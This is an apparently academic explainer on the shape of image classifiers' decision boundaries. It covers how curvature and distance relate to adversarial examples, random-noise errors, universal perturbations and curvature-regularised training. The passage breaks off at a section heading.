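This estimate can be wrong even when the boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary is a plane and the lead at distance $n$ from it is $n^3 + n$. At a distance of 3, the lead is 30 and its gradient is 28, so the estimate is 30/28, or about 1.07. The estimate is too low because the lead does not grow in proportion to distance. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the gradient's direction until they reached the boundary, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the shortest one they had found. For 7% of images, however, this path left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary.

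The lines between boundary points are better evidence of bending, but they can connect distant parts of the boundary, while Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at single points. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used different inputs. They gave their network 200 wavelet coefficients, chosen from 4,096 as the most informative, which summarise an image's pattern at different scales. This choice may have removed many of the directions in which a network that takes every pixel as input has a flat boundary. They expected their observations to hold for networks trained on pixels, but their experiments used only the coefficients.

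### Fifty directions to a nearby boundary

Paiton and colleagues asked how many perpendicular directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two versions of a ResNet-50, one trained naturally (without adversarial examples) and one trained adversarially with changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5. For each image they searched for one adversarial change after another. The $m$-th change $\delta_m$ minimises

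$$\frac{1}{L(x + \delta_m)} + c\,\|\delta_m\|,$$

where $L$ is the loss for the correct label and $c$ sets the penalty on length. The change must give the image a wrong label, keep every pixel value valid, and be perpendicular to all the changes found before it. The first change therefore points to the closest boundary that the search can find, and later ones usually have to go farther. The search stopped at the 50 changes per image mentioned earlier.

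Paiton and colleagues report the network's accuracy for changes of various lengths along each of the first ten directions. Dividing each by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of the 100 images for which the boundary lies within a given distance.

| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
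| Natural | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 81% |

For the naturally trained network, the typical distance is slightly more than 0.1 in the first direction and less than 0.25 in the tenth, with most of the increase in the first few directions. A person can see the changes from around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the naturally trained one.

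The boundary could still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the changes and searched for the boundary along each. They repeated the search while enlarging the subspace from one dimension to 50. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, although in a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away between the original directions than along them.

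These averages exclude directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. This left at least 40% of the sampled directions for the naturally trained network and at least 60% for the other. The boundary is therefore close in a large part of the subspace, but not necessarily on every side of the image.

Pixel limits matter more on MNIST. In six-dimensional subspaces for the naturally trained network, the boundary was out of range in 90% of the sampled directions.

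### How the boundary can be flat and curved at once

If the boundaries were flat, there could not be fifty perpendicular directions that each reach a boundary close to the image. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. An image in CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes, so nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. The search is not exact, and if the first step were slightly off course, a later step could still reach the same flat boundary. But if the first step missed by 10 degrees, the second would have to be almost six times as long as the shortest path. The measured distances grow much more slowly than that, so the boundary must curve towards the image in many directions.

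A simple surface shows how this can happen while most directions stay flat. Put the image at the origin, with the closest boundary point 0.1 away along the last axis, and let the boundary bend towards the image with a curvature of 8 in 50 directions and not at all in the other 3,021:

$$x_{3072} = 0.1 - 4\,\big(x_1^2 + \dots + x_{50}^2\big).$$

A step along any of the 50 curved directions reaches the boundary when $4t^2 = 0.1$, at a distance of 0.16, while a step along a flat direction never reaches it. As in the earlier example of a boundary that bends in only ten directions, nearly every random slice would look flat, but an attacker who searched for the curved directions would find the boundary close in all 50.

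Curvature measurements partly support this picture. Paiton and colleagues found much more extreme curvature within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. If adversarial directions were unrelated to the boundary's curvature, the two kinds of subspace would have shown similar curvature. The result agrees with the overlap that Fawzi and colleagues found using different networks and a different method.

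The sign of the curvature is harder to reconcile with the example, where the boundary bends towards the image. Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs, but for the naturally trained network the average was negative, even within the adversarial subspaces. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image.

The corner of a room suggests how both can be true. Someone standing near the corner has a wall close by in two perpendicular directions, though neither wall bends towards them and both could even bulge slightly into the room. The second wall is close because the surface turns at the corner. Paiton and colleagues appear to have measured curvature mainly where the adversarial directions cross the boundary, which corresponds to the middle of each wall, so they could have missed sharper bends in between. Measuring curvature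 along the path from one crossing to the next would test this explanation.

### Natural and adversarial training

The training method affected the boundary more than the architecture did. The adversarially trained ResNet-50's boundaries were farther from the images than those of the naturally trained one. They were also flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The flattening was strongest close to the images, and stronger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones, which had less curvature to remove.

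Paiton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. Its curvature profiles were similar to those of the ResNet-50 with the same kind of training. Boundary distances hardly differed between the two naturally trained networks, but with adversarial training the larger network's boundaries were farther from the images, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest.

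Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. Afterward, the 50 adversarial changes for an image in the ResNet-50 led to a more even mix of wrong labels for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues took this to mean that the nearest classes depend less on similarity of meaning. The effect was weaker in the larger network, where the mix became more even for only six classes.

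The curvature results come from at most 50 images per network, and only from networks with smooth units. Paiton and colleagues used only one training run for each CIFAR-10 network, although on MNIST, boundary distances varied less between five training runs than between images. Both datasets consist of very small images. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues' detector estimated only the average curvature, which cannot show how many directions are curved.

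## What does boundary shape predict about random noise and universal perturbations?

If a decision boundary is flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few, random noise should rarely cross it, but a deliberately chosen perturbation should cross it easily. Researchers have made this precise for two kinds of perturbation. Semi-random noise is the smallest change that fools a network within a randomly chosen subspace of the input space, and it mainly tests how flat the boundary is. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that fools a network on most images, and it depends on features of the boundary that recur near different images.

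### Semi-random noise near a flat boundary

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues asked how far an attacker has to move an image to fool a classifier when the change must lie in a random subspace $S$. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $D$ from the image, and let $n$ be the unit vector that points from the image straight at the boundary. A change $r$ reaches the boundary when $n \cdot r = D$. Within $S$, the direction that approaches the boundary fastest is $P_S n$, the projection of $n$ onto $S$. A step of length $t$ in that direction brings the image $t\,\|P_S n\|$ closer to the boundary, so the smallest change in $S$ that fools the classifier has length $D/\|P_S n\|$.

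If $S$ is a random subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, it contains on average a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of $n$. The projection is therefore about $\sqrt{m/d}$ long, which gives

$$\|r_S\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; D.$$

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. Along one random direction, the boundary is about 388 times as far away as it is at its closest point. That multiple falls to 123 if an attacker can combine ten random directions, and to 10 if the attacker can combine 1,505 directions, or 1% of $d$.

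These factors determine whether a person would see the change. If the boundary distance is 0.15, a typical value for the ImageNet attacks described earlier, random noise has to shift each pixel value by about 0.15, or 38 steps on the 255-step scale, which is plainly visible. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions has to shift each value by only about one step. So an image can withstand a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to a change that is almost entirely random.

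For a single direction, the law is only a rough guide because the angle between a random direction and $n$ varies so much. Along half of all directions, the flat boundary is more than 575 times as far away as its nearest point, and along 5% of them it is more than 6,000 times as far. The variation shrinks quickly as the subspace grows. For subspaces with 250 dimensions or more, the bounds that Fawzi and colleagues proved for two classes are within about 13% of the law and hold with a probability of at least 90%.

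The team also tried a non-random subspace, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for about every 228 pixel values. Adding a combination of these words to a photograph, too faintly to see, made a network label it "pineapple".

### How flat does the boundary have to be?

The law can survive some curvature, but not much. On the way to a flat boundary, an image in a small random subspace travels mostly sideways, over a distance of about $t = D\sqrt{d/m}$. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ moves away from its tangent plane by about

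$$\frac{\kappa t^2}{2} = \frac{\kappa D^2}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{m}.$$

The flat estimate is good only if this is small compared with $D$, so $\kappa D$ has to be small compared with $m/d$. The theorem that Fawzi and colleagues proved for curved boundaries has a condition of this form:

$$\kappa D \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

The factor $\zeta$ depends on $m$ and on the required probability that the result holds. It is close to 1 for large subspaces. If every nearby boundary meets the condition and $m$ is large, the smallest fooling change is very likely to be about 0.875 to 1.45 times the length the law predicts.

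The condition is extremely strict for a single random direction. Even without $\zeta$, the product of curvature and boundary distance must stay below $0.2/d$. For the photograph above, this means the boundary can bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is 750,000 times the boundary distance. With $\zeta$, which is about 1,087 if the result is to hold for two classes with 80% probability, the required radius is more than 800 million times the boundary distance. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, a radius of about 550 times the boundary distance is enough.

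This condition uses the ball measure of curvature. A ReLU network's boundary has creases, which make that measure infinite, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the networks on which Fawzi and colleagues tested the law.

The law still held there. For each of 1,000 images per network, the team drew a new random subspace, searched it for the smallest change that fooled the network, and divided that change's length by the length the law predicts. The table lists the average ratios. Its last column gives the average for a single, perfectly flat boundary. That average exceeds 1 in small subspaces because unlucky draws raise it more than lucky draws lower it.

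| Network | $m = d/4$ | $m = d/16$ | $m = d/100$ | Flat boundary, $m = d/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the boundary was slightly farther from the image in small subspaces than a flat boundary would be. The boundary may bend away from the image on average, as the curvature measurements near natural images suggest, or the search for it may work less well in small subspaces.

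Fawzi and colleagues took the law's success as a sign that the boundaries have little curvature. But they looked at the curvature only in random two-dimensional slices, which usually miss sharp bends if there are only a few. In his thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli shows other slices in which the same kind of boundary curves strongly.

So the experiment supports the weaker conclusion that bends in different directions have little net effect on a random subspace. This still rules out some shapes, such as the example surface in the previous section, which bends towards the image in 50 directions and never stops bending. That surface would give a ratio below 0.7 for $m = d/100$, whereas LeNet's ratio on CIFAR-10 was 1.10. In real networks, bends towards the image must either end a short way out or be offset by bends away from it.

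### From noise errors to boundary distance

The smallest subspaces in the table have about 8, 31 and 1,505 dimensions, so the experiment does not cover a single random direction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested that case in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* by inferring the distance to the boundary from the number of errors that random noise causes.

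Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per pixel value moves an image along $n$ by a Gaussian amount that also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The noisy image crosses a flat boundary if this amount exceeds $D$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$. The error rate is then $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, and solving for the distance gives

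$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If noise causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that is a distance of 0.23. Noise of this size typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54, so a 1% error rate implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network's error rate was 1%, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some of them trained on noisy images. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The comparison extends the evidence for approximate flatness to single random directions, although the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

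The clearest departure was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose boundaries were farther from the images than its error rate under noise implied. Several flat boundaries around each image could produce this result without any curvature. If nine flat boundaries surround an image at the same distance and each causes a ninth of the errors, an error rate of 1% puts them all about 3.06 standard deviations away, compared with 2.33 for a single flat boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training gives most images a more even mix of neighbouring classes, which fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the difference.

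The distance from an image to the decision boundary can depend heavily on the class across it. When noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to choose any wrong class found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Unless the network labels that many noisy copies "indri", the boundary must bend away from the image there.

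Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than a network's performance in noise would predict, so the boundary need not have a strange shape. But the formula only allows noise errors and adversarial examples to be predicted from each other. It doesn't explain why the boundary is close enough to cause either. The team also compared noisy images with a limit from concentration of measure that holds for a boundary of any shape.

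### One perturbation for most images

An ordinary adversarial change is made for one image and usually has little effect on others. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change $v$ that fools a network on most images. They required that $\|v\| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is a chosen size limit, and that $v$ change the network's label for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of natural images.

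Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If $v$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes $x_i + v$ across the boundary, adds this to $v$, and trims $v$ back to the size limit. It repeats this pass until $v$ fools the required share of the images. The resulting $v$ is not necessarily the smallest possible universal perturbation, and visiting the images in a different order gives a different result.

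The team computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 50,000 others. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 on a 255-point scale, the rate across six networks ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 2,000 on the same scale, about 4% of an average image's length, it ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class for the 1,000 classes, fooled more than 30% of new images.

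The perturbations also transferred between networks, with fooling rates from 39% to 74%. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than half of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool a network on a typical ImageNet image. Under the semi-random noise law, dividing this length by 388 gives a boundary distance of roughly 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as an adversarial change made for one image, but about a tenth as long as random noise with the same effect. Random vectors of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, while the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

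A single vector can do much better than random noise only if the boundaries near different images face in related directions. To look for a relation, the team computed the shortest adversarial change for many images, which gives the boundary's normal near each one. The normals lay largely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. Random vectors of length 2,000 from the span of its 100 leading directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images.

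### What flat boundaries can explain

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved two theorems about when universal perturbations must exist. Both set the boundary distance to 1 for every image. In one of them, the boundary near each image is flat, and its normal lies mostly in a shared subspace with $m$ dimensions. If at least a share $1 - \eta$ of each normal's length lies in this subspace, there is a vector $v$ of length at most

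$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\eta)}$$

such that, for a share $1 - \delta$ of images, either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label.

The proof draws $v$ at random from the shared subspace, so the semi-random noise calculation applies with $m$ in place of $d$. In the full input space, a random vector's component along a given normal is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, but in a subspace that contains the normal it is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the normals share 100 dimensions, a random vector from that subspace needs to be only about 10 times as long as the distance to the boundary, compared with 388 times in the full input space.

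The theorem allows both $v$ and $-v$ because, when a flat boundary separates two classes, a step that pushes one class across it takes the other farther away. A fixed vector can therefore fool the classifier on only about half of a balanced dataset. This restriction disappears when there are many classes, and universal perturbations can then exist even if every boundary is flat. In a linear classifier with scores $w_k \cdot x$, adding $v$ raises the score of class $k$ by $w_k \cdot v$, whatever the image is. If $v$ is long enough, the class with the largest $w_k \cdot v$ has the highest score for every image, so $v$ fools the classifier on all images outside that class.

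Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought that flat boundaries do not allow universal perturbations as small as the ones found, because the normals of deep networks spread over more dimensions than those of a linear classifier. A linear classifier's normals span at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes. When the normals spread over more dimensions, the flat theorem gives only a large upper bound on the perturbation's length. For $m = 100$ and a fooling rate of 90%, the bound is 165 times the boundary distance, about four times the length of the perturbations in the experiments. But an upper bound can be loose, so this alone does not show that the flat account fails.

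### Boundaries that bend towards the data

The other theorem replaces the flat boundary with one that bends towards the data along shared directions. If an image lies below a boundary that curves down on both sides, moving it far enough sideways in either direction takes it across. When the boundary bends down along the same direction near most images, the same sideways step will fool the network on most of them, and so will the opposite step.

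The theorem assumes a subspace of $m$ dimensions with the following property. For almost every image, the boundary bends towards the image at least as sharply as a parameter $\kappa$ requires, along all but a share $\beta$ of the subspace's directions. There is then a single vector of length at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

that fools the network on at least a share $1 - \delta - \beta$ of images.

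The term $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ comes from the boundary's curvature. In the quadratic model, the height of the boundary above the image falls roughly as $1 - \kappa t^2$, where $t$ is the sideways distance, and reaches zero at $t = 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. The other term allows for images where the boundary is tilted and the step leads slightly away from it. It shrinks as $m$ grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace has a smaller component along any one normal.

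The model leaves out the usual factor of one half, so $\kappa$ is half the ordinary curvature. If the boundary bends like a circle whose radius is five times the boundary distance, $\kappa$ is 0.1. With 100 shared directions and $\beta$ equal to zero, a perturbation 5.6 times as long as the boundary distance is then enough for a fooling rate of 90%. Much gentler bends would account for the ImageNet perturbations. A radius as large as about 57 times the boundary distance is enough to guarantee one that is 39 times as long as that distance.

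The condition applies to the whole plane containing the normal and the chosen direction, and it requires the boundary to keep bending for the full length of the perturbation, so curvature measured at one boundary point cannot confirm it. The paper prints the inequality in its boundary model backwards. For gentle bends, the printed version would make the network misclassify every unaltered image, but the proof uses the correct version.

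Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for shared directions by averaging the projected Hessians at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and taking the leading eigenvectors. In small subspaces spanned by these eigenvectors, LeNet's boundary also bent towards unseen images. The theorem suggests that random vectors from such a subspace should be universal perturbations. The team tested this with vectors a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. They compared the results with those for vectors from the subspace of boundary normals, the choice that follows from the flat theorem, and with those of the original algorithm.

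| Source of the perturbation | LeNet (CIFAR-10) | CaffeNet (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace of boundary normals | 65% | 38% |
| Shared curved directions | nearly 85% | 67.2% |
| Original algorithm | similar to curved directions | 85.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that curvature contains useful information. Vectors from the curved subspace did about as well as the algorithm but needed 100 training images instead of at least 2,000, and 65% was the best the normals achieved. The ImageNet comparison in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis is less evenly matched. For computational reasons, the curved perturbation there was the single most curved shared direction from 200 images, while the normals' perturbation was a random vector from 100 directions. The strongest single direction among the normals might have done better than 38%.

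Slices through the boundary gave independent support. The boundary bent strongly towards the images along perturbations from the original algorithm, which does not use curvature, but was nearly flat along random directions. The leading curved directions of LeNet and NiN also overlapped much more than random subspaces would, which may explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

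Universal perturbations are also hard to remove by training because there are many shared directions. Any two that the team computed for GoogLeNet had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1. When they trained VGG-F for five more passes on images altered by ten different universal perturbations, the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%. After another round, it rose to 80.0%.

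### Why the signs do not conflict

The theorem requires a boundary that bends towards the data, but Fawzi and colleagues found in 2017 that the average curvature near natural images has the opposite sign. Different sign conventions do not explain this, because Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis includes both results and defines the sign for both by the position of the image relative to the boundary.

The two results concern different parts of the curvature profile. Suppose a boundary has a curvature of 2 in ten directions and −0.02 in the other 3,061, where positive values mean that it bends towards the image. The average is about −0.013, so random noise meets a boundary that bends slightly away from the image, while an attacker who knows the ten directions meets one that bends sharply towards it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues selected the most positively curved directions, so the positive curvature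 near their training images was partly a result of the method. The finding is that the same directions also have positive curvature near images they had not used.

Paiton and colleagues' 2026 result is compatible with this, although they found negative average curvature even within subspaces of adversarial directions. They chose those directions separately for each image because the boundary was close along them. The boundary can be close in a given direction without bending towards most images in that direction.

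A decision boundary can bend towards nearly all the images, even though a surface that bends towards the images on one side bends away from those on the other. This is possible with many classes if the same class lies across the boundary from most images. Suppose that moving an image far enough either way along some direction takes it into the region labelled "frog". The boundary then bends towards images of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes and away from only the frogs. A large enough step in that direction would change the labels of about 90% of a balanced dataset to "frog" and leave the frogs' labels unchanged.

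Universal perturbations behave somewhat like this. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied one to the ImageNet validation images, GoogLeNet gave most of them one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm that computes the perturbation doesn't target a particular class. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

### Are universal directions the network's own features?

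In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) proposed that universal perturbations work because they contain patterns the network uses to recognise classes. In their view, curvature indicates how strongly the network responds to a pattern, and the dominant labels are the classes whose patterns the perturbation contains.

Curved directions were computed separately for each class, by comparing its score with that of the highest-scoring other class, and then added to images in increasing amounts. Adding the most positively curved directions raised the class's score until it exceeded all others. For a NiN network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a faint diamond pattern changed the classification of a deer image to frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. Adding the most negatively curved directions to images of the class made the network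 stop classifying them correctly. Flat directions had almost no effect.

The response was often roughly symmetric, so adding and subtracting a pattern both pushed the image towards the same class. A boundary that bends towards the image can produce this symmetry, but a flat boundary between two classes cannot. Jetley and colleagues suggested that the symmetry arises with natural images because a network has to recognise some patterns in either contrast. A bird, for example, can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. MNIST digits always have the same contrast, so networks trained on them need not respond symmetrically.

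They tested whether the networks use these directions for classification by removing everything from the images except the part in a chosen subspace. A small number of the most curved directions was often enough to recover much of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions recovered little. Accuracy on training and test images rose together as they added the most curved directions, and diverged only when they added less important ones. This is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's proposal that overfitting creates the vulnerable directions.

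These directions can be found without using curvature. Jetley and colleagues stacked DeepFool perturbations from many images, extracted their leading shared directions, and obtained similar accuracy curves. A method described in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also finds strong universal perturbations from a few images, using only first derivatives of a network's internal features. These results weaken the claim that curvature is the governing factor, because a network's first derivatives contain much of the same information.

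Jetley and colleagues' curvature estimates cannot settle the question, because they did not remove the normal direction from the Hessian. Some of their "curved" directions may reflect how the scores change on the way to the boundary rather than how the boundary bends. The better CIFAR-10 result for curved directions, nearly 85% against 65%, remains the main evidence that curvature adds something to the slopes.

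The accounts lead to different expectations about defences. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed making networks more robust by suppressing the shared curved directions. If the network needs those directions to recognise images, suppressing them should also reduce its accuracy.

Jetley and colleagues illustrated this tradeoff by shrinking ImageNet images and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet. Shrinking the images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side cut the fooling rate of perturbations made for the original network from 100% to 41.65%, but it also cut accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. When they made the perturbations ten times as long, which was still less than 2% of the length of an average image, the fooling rate rose to 88.30%. However, shrinking an image removes fine detail that any classifier might need, so the loss of accuracy is only indirect evidence about the shared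 directions.

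## Does flattening the boundary make a network robust?

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a network's decision boundaries flatter and moves them farther from the images. If the flattening causes the added distance, a trainer could flatten the boundaries directly, without generating adversarial examples. Several groups have tried this since 2018, and their networks became more robust. But most of their methods also made the loss less steep, and the experiment that best separates the two effects suggests that most of the gain came from the gentler slope.

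### How adversarial training changes the loss

In their 2018 work on curvature regularisation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with ResNet-18 networks already trained to classify images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained these networks a little longer on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Any change from a network's original geometry therefore came from this extra training.

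They measured loss curvature by computing the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 test images. Before the extra training, only a few eigenvalues were large. The extra training greatly reduced them, and slices through the decision boundary also looked flatter.

The extra training also narrowed the difference between weak and strong attacks. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. After the extra training, the network was much harder to fool, and the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The one-step attack was now almost as effective as the 20-step attack because the gradient at the image still predicted well how the loss would change over the whole step.

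This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since a linear function can be steep or shallow. Linearity lets small pixel changes add up, and the slope determines how large the total is.

### A bound on the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a relation between curvature and distance for two classes. The network classifies an image correctly as long as its loss $\ell(x)$ is below a threshold $t$, which is $\log 2$ for the usual loss. Let $c = t - \ell(x)$ be the gap that an attacker has to close, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the image, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian $H$, assumed positive. If the loss is quadratic near the image, a change $r$ fools the network when

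$$g \cdot r + \tfrac12\, r^\top H r \ge c.$$

The first term is at most $\|g\|\,\|r\|$ and the second at most $\tfrac12 \nu \|r\|^2$. Any change that fools the network must therefore satisfy

$$\|g\|\,\|r\| + \tfrac12\,\nu\,\|r\|^2 \ge c,$$

and solving this for the length of $r$ gives

$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

When the gap and the slope are both 1, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. It falls to 0.36 at a curvature of 10 and 0.13 at a curvature of 100. When the curvature is large, the bound is close to $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, so the curvature has to fall by a factor of four to double the bound.

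Replacing $\|g\|$ with $|g \cdot u|$ in the formula, where $u$ is the direction of greatest curvature, gives an upper bound, because a step along $u$ must reach the threshold within that distance. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along $u$. With a curvature of 10 and a cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and $u$, the average before the extra training, the bounds are 0.36 and 0.41, so other factors can change the distance to the threshold only slightly.

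However, the bounds hold the slope and the gap fixed. With no curvature, the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the slope, $c/\|g\|$, which is 0.01 if the slope is 100 times the gap. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are flat and still pass very close to the data.

The quadratic approximation can also greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose that the lead of the correct class is 10 at the image and falls linearly with a slope of 10, so that the boundary is flat and 1 unit away. The usual loss at the image has a slope of about 0.00045 and a curvature of about 0.0045. With these values, the bound gives a distance of 17. The loss is almost level where the network is confident and rises steeply only near the boundary, so low loss curvature at a confidently classified image does not guarantee that the boundary is far away.

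### Training for low curvature

To test whether flattening causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a training method called CURE (curvature regularisation). It adds a curvature penalty to the ordinary loss and never trains on the labels of adversarial examples. A natural penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. Estimating that average takes many gradient calculations per image. Since only a few directions are strongly curved and the gradient lies close to them, CURE uses a single direction,

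$$z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|}.$$

For each image, the method computes the gradient of the loss, takes a step of length $h$ along $z$, and computes the gradient again. The penalty is the squared change,

$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2.$$

The trainer then updates the weights to lower the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this penalty. The team started from a normally trained network and trained it this way for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes per image, compared with around ten for a strong attack.

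The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

These gains persisted under stronger tests. With 100 steps, the attack lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested both CURE networks with AutoAttack and measured accuracies of 33.7% and 38.5%. The accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell by about as much, from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. CURE therefore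 provides real robustness, but less than adversarial training does.

### Penalising departures from linearity

A Hessian describes the loss at a single point, but an attack moves some distance away from it. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measured how badly the gradient at an image predicts the loss anywhere within the attack limit:

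$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)\,\big|.$$

When $\gamma$ is small, the loss is nearly linear around $x$. By the definition of $\gamma$, a change $\delta$ within the limit can alter the loss by at most $|\delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma$. Their method uses a short gradient search to find the point where the linear prediction is worst, then penalises both terms there.

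They compared it with adversarial training and CURE on CIFAR-10, using the same WideResNet design and smooth units for all three.

| Training | Unaltered | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| Local linearity | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training did best against the weak attack, but the local linearity method lost less as the attack grew stronger. The local linearity network's accuracy under AutoAttack was later measured at 52.84%. Of the 49 networks that Croce and Hein tested in their main comparison, it was the only one whose published figure they did not lower.

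On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, the method reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours instead of 36. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods scored just over 6% and the local linearity network was much less accurate on unaltered images. Qin and colleagues used a weaker attack and only 1,000 images for the ImageNet tests, so these results are less certain than those for CIFAR-10.

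### Is it the curvature or the slope?

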